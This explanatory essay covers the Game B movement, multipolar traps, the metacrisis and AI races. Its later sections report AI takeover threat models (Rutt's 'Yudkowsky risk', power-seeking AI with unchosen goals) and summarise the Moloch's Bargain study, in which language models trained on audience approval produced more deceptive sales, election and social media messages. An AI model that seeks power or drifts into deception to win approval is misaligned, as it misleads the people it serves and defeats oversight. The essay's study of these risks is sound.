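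Hall expected a higher exponent because he thought Game B would be better at inventing things. He argued that bosses and bonuses suit a factory but distract people exploring a problem with no known answer. There is some evidence for this. In a 1962 experiment by the psychologist Sam Glucksberg, people offered cash took longer to solve a puzzle requiring insight than people who weren't. Wikipedia, which volunteers built, also outlasted Microsoft's commercial encyclopedia.

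But Game A can copy what works. Linux, the free operating system, began as a student's hobby, and large technology companies now pay many of the programmers who maintain it. Rutt himself told Denizen that Game A would adopt the circular economy, in which people keep reusing materials, because it is a good strategy. Hall might reply that companies can't copy real coherence without giving up their hierarchies. To replace Game A, Game B would need an advantage like that, which rivals couldn't copy without adopting Game B themselves.

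Hall also said that Game B must put more effort into wisdom than into power, because faster invention alone would "just blow us up faster". This makes the race harder, because a rival that ignored the condition could put everything into power. Game B would have to be so much more inventive than its rival that it could win while putting less than half of its effort into power.

### What if a rival attacks?

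Even on Hall's figures, Game B would spend 70 periods as the weaker side. A neighbour that saw it growing would have strong reason to attack early. In *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), Andrew Bard Schmookler argued that one aggressive tribe is enough to end peace for all the others. Those tribes can be destroyed or absorbed, or they can flee or become as warlike as the aggressor, and in every case the ways of power spread.

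Small societies sometimes manage without an army. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and when rebels invaded from Nicaragua in 1955, the Organization of American States helped it survive. An EarlyB the size of a small country might find protectors in the same way, but once Game B replaced the protectors too, it would have to defend itself. It would also be unwise to begin in a failed state, since a neighbor may invade, as Ethiopia invaded Somalia in 2006.

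Hall answers that invention now matters more in war than numbers, so the more inventive side should be able to defend itself. That may be right, but Game B would have to build weapons, and rivals would copy them. Game B would then be in the kind of arms race it is supposed to end. Defences that are useless for attack would ease this problem, if people could invent enough of them.

### What if a member cheats?

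Rutt raised this objection with Hall. He quoted the biologist David Sloan Wilson's principle that selfish people beat altruists within a group, though altruistic groups beat selfish ones. A cooperative group therefore has to control its own cheats, and Rutt had seen new communities fail at this. Some became dictatorships, while others were so reluctant to judge anyone that nobody took out the rubbish and everybody left.

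Hall compared justice to looking after a two-year-old having a tantrum. A good parent stops the child from hurting anyone, without anger, and then tries to find out what is wrong. Hall would treat an irrational man with a gun much the same way, disarming him first and asking questions afterwards. He also believes that in a well-made Game B, cheating would always be against the cheat's long-term interest. Rutt liked the description but thought there was "a lot more work to be done".

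Small size helps groups cooperate. The Hutterites, Christian farmers in North America who hold their property in common, divide a colony once it passes about 150 people. They find that larger colonies need formal laws and police, according to research by Dunbar and the anthropologist Richard Sosis quoted in Squishy Computer's *Dunbar-scale social*.

Rutt also wanted people to move easily between ProtoBs, which would weaken the effect of small size. Someone who can cheat one community and move to the next has less reason to cooperate than someone who will face the same neighbours again. The communities could share records of who had behaved badly, but a false accusation would then follow its victim to every community. They would need fair hearings and appeals, in effect rebuilding courts. According to the course, every ProtoB needs at least a rudimentary justice system and would ideally even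 sell justice to outsiders as a service.

### How long do such communities last?

The course calls the history of utopias and intentional communities (groups that choose to live together by shared principles) "primarily a history of failures". Sosis studied 200 communes founded in the nineteenth-century United States. After twenty years, 39% of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6% of the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifices, such as giving up alcohol, tended to last longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not.

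Most of Game B's proposals are secular, so these figures are discouraging. Rutt hoped that "conviviality", the pleasure of living among friends, would hold people together instead. Hall cited work by Joe Edelman, an early member of the group, who asked people what they cared about and later checked what had fulfilled them. People found a potluck picnic more fulfilling than a fancy dinner or an expensive holiday. But this doesn't show that they could share a budget with the other guests for 20 years.

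The Israeli kibbutzim, which Rutt had studied, are a more hopeful case. Most were secular, and many have lasted for generations. They also changed a great deal. Committees took over much of the work of the weekly meeting, and most kibbutzim now pay members different wages for different jobs. They also had a state and an army around them. RadicalxChange's *Secret Societies, Network States, Burning Man, Zuzalu, and More* points out that communities that openly oppose the society around them often do worse, because outside forces crush them.

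Hall and Rutt expected many ProtoBs to fail and hoped that the survivors would learn from the failures. This is a reasonable way to experiment if somebody records what went wrong. The course proposes that groups write down whatever works as an "X-in-a-box", a recipe that others can adapt, for example to start a school. It would be just as useful for groups to write down what didn't work.

### Is the idea too vague to test?

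People inside the movement have also complained that it is vague. In *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026), and Thoughts On Philanthropy And Culture-Building*, Laurenson (2026) recalls that Game B conversations were often so abstract that they "drove me up the wall". She joined in 2013 and stayed fond of the people, but mostly avoided the online discussions.

Hall told Denizen that definitions mislead people who want to stop thinking. He would rather people use them as sailors use stars, to steer by and not to reach. He also said that decades passed between the theory behind the laser and the first working laser, although the laser was a much narrower problem with far more funding. But physicists could test that theory in the meantime because it made exact predictions about how atoms absorb and emit light, whereas Game B has no equation that makes such predictions.

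People could test some claims about Game B in a single village. According to the course, a ProtoB should make life cheaper for its members and ensure that no member in good standing is homeless or friendless. The course also suggests that healthy living, care from neighbours and shared insurance could cut the cost of health care by half or more. Anyone could compare a ProtoB's members with similar people who had applied but not yet moved in, and count how many members still lived there after five years.

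## How does the framing relate to Moloch, the metacrisis and AI risk?

Scott Alexander published the essay "Meditations on Moloch" in 2014, about two years after Rutt's group first met in Staunton, and much of it could also describe Game A. Alexander asks why people keep up arrangements that nearly all of them hate. His answer is the multipolar trap, in which rivals must each give up something they value or lose. Once all of them have given it up, nobody is ahead any more and they have lost what they valued.

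One of his examples is an island settled by a few rats. While food is plentiful, they have time to make art. When the island fills up, the rats who spend every waking hour looking for food raise more young than the artists do, and after some generations there are no artists.

Alexander thinks four things have kept human life from going the same way: spare resources, physical limits on how hard people can push one another, markets and elections that reward pleasing customers and voters, and coordination through law and custom. He expects technology to erode all of them except coordination. A coffee grower has to offer tolerable pay while he needs human pickers, but not once a robot can pick the beans. This closely resembles Schmachtenberger's argument that technology makes rivalry deadly.

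Schmachtenberger and Hall expect Game A to destroy itself, whereas the traps Alexander describes can last. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses. Every citizen hates the rule, but nobody dares to be the first to stop, so it could go on indefinitely. Someone who doubts that Game A will destroy itself could therefore still want to replace it.

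The blog Nintil argues that Alexander is too pessimistic, because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, when niceness might win even if they were 95% selfish. A little concern for others can be enough when the harm falls on many people. If one of the ten companies skips the safety precaution, it gains 3 points and its nine rivals lose a total of 9. A company that cared about a rival's point 5% as much as its own would weigh a gain of 3 against a loss of 0.45 and still skip the precaution. With 100 companies, the rivals would lose 99 points, which it would count as 4.95, so it would take the precaution. But it would still earn less than rivals that skip it, and if investors move their money to whoever earns most, the kind companies will shrink.

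### A gardener or a network

Alexander's remedy is nearly the opposite of Game B. He calls the opposite of a trap a garden, and thinks a garden needs a gardener. He hopes people will build one, a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to end such competition for good. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith connects this hope to Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order coordinated enough to avoid these traps, and concludes that Alexander "will risk Stalin, at least substantially".

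The idea of Moloch is compatible with central power. Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who helped popularize it, told Clearer Thinking that a contest ending in a benevolent one-party system would technically not be "Molochian", because the result would be desirable. Rutt and Hall do object to central power. Hall thinks insiders learn to exploit any hierarchy, and even an absolute monarch depends on generals and tax collectors who want things for themselves. A superintelligent AI might not depend on anyone, which is why it appeals to Alexander, but then nobody could correct it if its values turned out slightly wrong.

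Alexander's essay also contains a good argument against Game B, though he aimed it at people who wanted to wall off a traditional society. People inside the wall can ban dangerous research, but outsiders will continue it. Those inside must then lose, join the race or spend more and more on the wall. Game B's communities would face the same choice if they gave up a technology that their neighbours kept.

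The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Alexander on his blog Overcoming Bias, warns against giving up competition at the largest scales. He argues that competition has so far been the only robust cure for "system rot", and that global governance or global norms could rot too. Hall agrees that societies rot, but he concludes that people need a new kind of society, while Hanson thinks they need rivals to replace whichever society has rotted. Game B partly addresses this problem because its communities could fail one at a time while others carried on, whereas Alexander's gardener would have no replacement. Relying on competition has also become more dangerous, because a modern state can rot while it still has nuclear weapons.

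### The metacrisis and the third attractor

Schmachtenberger and others use the word "metacrisis" for the claim that ecological, political, technological and other crises share underlying causes. In 2022 the historian Adam Tooze popularized a less sweeping term, "polycrisis", for separate shocks that make one another worse, as when the pandemic and the war in Ukraine both pushed up food prices. He doubted that anyone could trace such shocks to a single cause or end them with a single fix. A government that believes in a polycrisis might build up grain reserves to keep a foreign war from causing a famine. Someone who believes in a metacrisis would still expect another disaster soon, unless people dealt with the rivalry behind it.

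In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction*, Schmachtenberger described the danger as visiting aliens might see it. They would see people with exponential technology making decisions much as they did in the Stone Age, and would probably expect them to blow themselves up. To avoid this, he said, humanity must quickly make its "social technologies", or ways of governing itself, good enough to guide its physical ones.

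Schmachtenberger sees two ways for civilization to fail, according to the writer Benjamin Life's summary in P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*. One is catastrophe, in which a breakdown in one system spreads to the rest. The other is dystopia, in which a central power watches and controls everybody to prevent catastrophe. Avoiding one makes the other more likely. For example, if anyone could make a deadly virus at home, a government might want a camera in every home, and tearing down the cameras would expose people to the virus again.

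Schmachtenberger's "third attractor" is a civilization that falls into neither. Rutt's "fifth attractor" is a similar hope, set against a longer list of bad alternatives. Alexander also describes a trade-off between tyranny and a lack of coordination, but he doubts that ordinary politics offers a way out. Life's summary calls the third attractor participatory and "antifragile", meaning it grows stronger under stress. These qualities are attractive, but listing them doesn't explain how to stop the virus without surveillance.

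In Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), Rutt described an argument against his own project that he had found while preparing to present Game B to a possible funder in late 2022. Since at least 1914, he said, military power has depended on economic and technical strength, so countries that fear attack can't stop growing, even if no war comes. Game B would need "deep peace", in which war has become unthinkable.

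He admitted he didn't know how to get there but suggested two parts of an answer. Governments would keep no secrets, so any citizen could inspect any building and read any document. If someone found preparations for war, everyone else would respond in agreed steps, up to killing the offenders if necessary.

This would not need a central watcher, but it runs into both of Schmachtenberger's dangers. Citizens who can read every government document can also read the instructions for making weapons. Letting a crowd decide when the evidence justifies killing also gives it a lot of power.

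In *What's a Meta For?*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2022) criticizes this way of thinking for using a future utopia to ignore people at risk now. He prefers gradual change that pays attention to who gets hurt. His example is Neom, a planned Saudi desert city whose developers forced out 20,000 Bedouins. The comparison is unfair to Game B, which plans no state megaproject, but his criticism does apply to careless talk of a metacrisis. If every crisis has the same cause, working on only one can seem pointless, even when it would save many lives.

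### Is AI part of Game A or a separate danger?

In 2019 Hall treated the AI race as an example of Game A, and Schmachtenberger said on The Jim Rutt Show that dealing with one scenario for artificial general intelligence would not gain much time. He called the situation "overdetermined", meaning that enough separate things could lead to disaster that preventing one makes little difference.

By 2023 Rutt was crediting Schmachtenberger with a further argument, that AI speeds up Game A as a whole. It helps companies launch more products, advertise them better and run their factories more efficiently, so they reach the planet's limits sooner and Game B has less time to grow. Rutt thought this was a real risk, but that Schmachtenberger underestimated how much AI would help outsiders. He pointed out that personal computers had destroyed nearly every computer company that existed before 1977, except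 IBM. That example gives little support to the case for Game B, though, because the winners included Microsoft and Apple, which soon became successful Game A companies themselves.

Rutt counted this as one of six AI risks:

- An AI designs a smarter successor, which does the same, until one of them takes over and kills everyone. Rutt called this "Yudkowsky risk", after the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.
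- People use existing AI to do harm, for example to run a police state.
- AI accelerates Game A.
- People hand over more and more decisions to AI and lose the ability to make them. Rutt took this one from Landry.
- Data centres, chip factories and power stations gradually take over the living world. This was also Landry's idea, and Rutt had doubts about it.
- People live at more and more removes from reality, as AI filters what they see and builds virtual worlds for them.

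He wanted the American government to fund a major research effort on Yudkowsky risk, but he thought that kind of AI was perhaps 20 years away. Three years later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was already proposing legislation to restrain it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a speed limit on AI self-improvement among Amodei's principles for legislation.

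Rutt later interviewed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about superhuman AI and called the subject "highly salient". In 2026 he arranged a conversation with Life Itself about AI, existential risk and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations.

Soares and Yudkowsky argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that companies train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so an AI can end up with goals that nobody chose. Alignment is the technical work of preventing this. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky as thinking that any sufficiently capable agent tends to seek power, so the underlying problem with a dangerous AI is that it has the wrong values.

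If that is right, ending rivalry would not be enough. A laboratory with no competitors, staffed by kind people in a flourishing Game B, could still build such an AI by mistake. A competitive world might avoid the mistake if some company found a cheap and reliable method of alignment, since its rivals don't want an AI to kill them either and would have good reason to copy the method.

Alignment would not end rivalry. If two hostile armies each had AI that obeyed its generals perfectly, their arms race would go faster. Yet Schmachtenberger's claim that solving one AGI scenario buys little time seems too strong. A superintelligent AI whose goal really was to help people might design vaccines against engineered viruses or work out how to check that a rival was keeping to a treaty, so solving alignment could make many of the other problems easier.

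### Training AI to please an audience

In 2019, Hall also feared what he called the "war on sense-making", in which companies and political campaigns would use AI and cognitive science to manipulate what people buy and believe, until people could no longer think clearly about anything else. El and Zou tested a small version of this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025).

El and Zou gave two small language models, Qwen and Llama, three jobs: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, the model wrote two messages. Another AI, playing 20 people, commented on both and chose between them. They then trained the model on whichever message the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, which the table shows, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate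 AI checked how many messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Model and task | Contests won against its untrained self | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
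| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase on social media, which amounts to about three more posts with disinformation in every hundred. For elections, the abstract lists Llama's gain in votes alongside Qwen's rise in disinformation, as if they came from the same model, so the table is a better guide.

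Win rates and dishonesty did not always rise together. Llama won more social media contests while spreading less disinformation. With the simpler training, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but it won almost no extra contests.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's sales pitches. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulated audience. This doesn't show that the false claims caused the preference.

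A simulation like this can show that rewarding a model for approval makes it more deceptive even when nobody asks it to lie, but not how much deception a real market would produce. The simulated customers never examined what they bought, left a bad review or asked for a refund, so each sale was a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

Even a monopoly that trained its AI to win approval could get the same result, because during training each model's messages competed only with each other. So the findings support the technical worry about alignment at least as much as the worry about Moloch.

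### Can AI companies hold back?

If the AI race is a multipolar trap, a company that slows down should lose to those that don't. Amodei described an attempt to slow down in a November 2026 essay. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers the essay for the news site Axios, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its main passage.

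Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its American rivals, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. Against a Chinese rival 6 to 12 months behind, the same delay would use up 12% to 23% of the lead.

The delay shows that a competitor can choose to hold back when it would still be ahead afterward, but not that the company could hold back for years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, "but not far enough".

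Amodei also wants laws that would bind his competitors. Mowshowitz lists risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access. Someone who feels trapped by competition would be expected to want such laws, and they are the usual way out, but an American law would not bind a laboratory in China.

How much that matters depends on how long alignment will take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks depend heavily on how developers train, inspect and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. If making AI safe takes three extra months, a country with a six-month lead can take that time and still be ahead. If it takes five years, the country can't do that alone.

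Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland's plan resembles tit for tat, which also begins by cooperating. A player using tit for tat can recover from losing the first round because many more follow, but Amodei fears that a country that loses the AI race might not get another chance.

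Any agreement, whether with China or between companies, would also have to make it in each party's interest to hold back. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Under a voluntary pledge with no such penalty, a company that skips a precaution gains as much as it would without the pledge. A promise to share information about precautions and incidents could still be useful, because companies can't reward one another for holding back unless they know who has done it.
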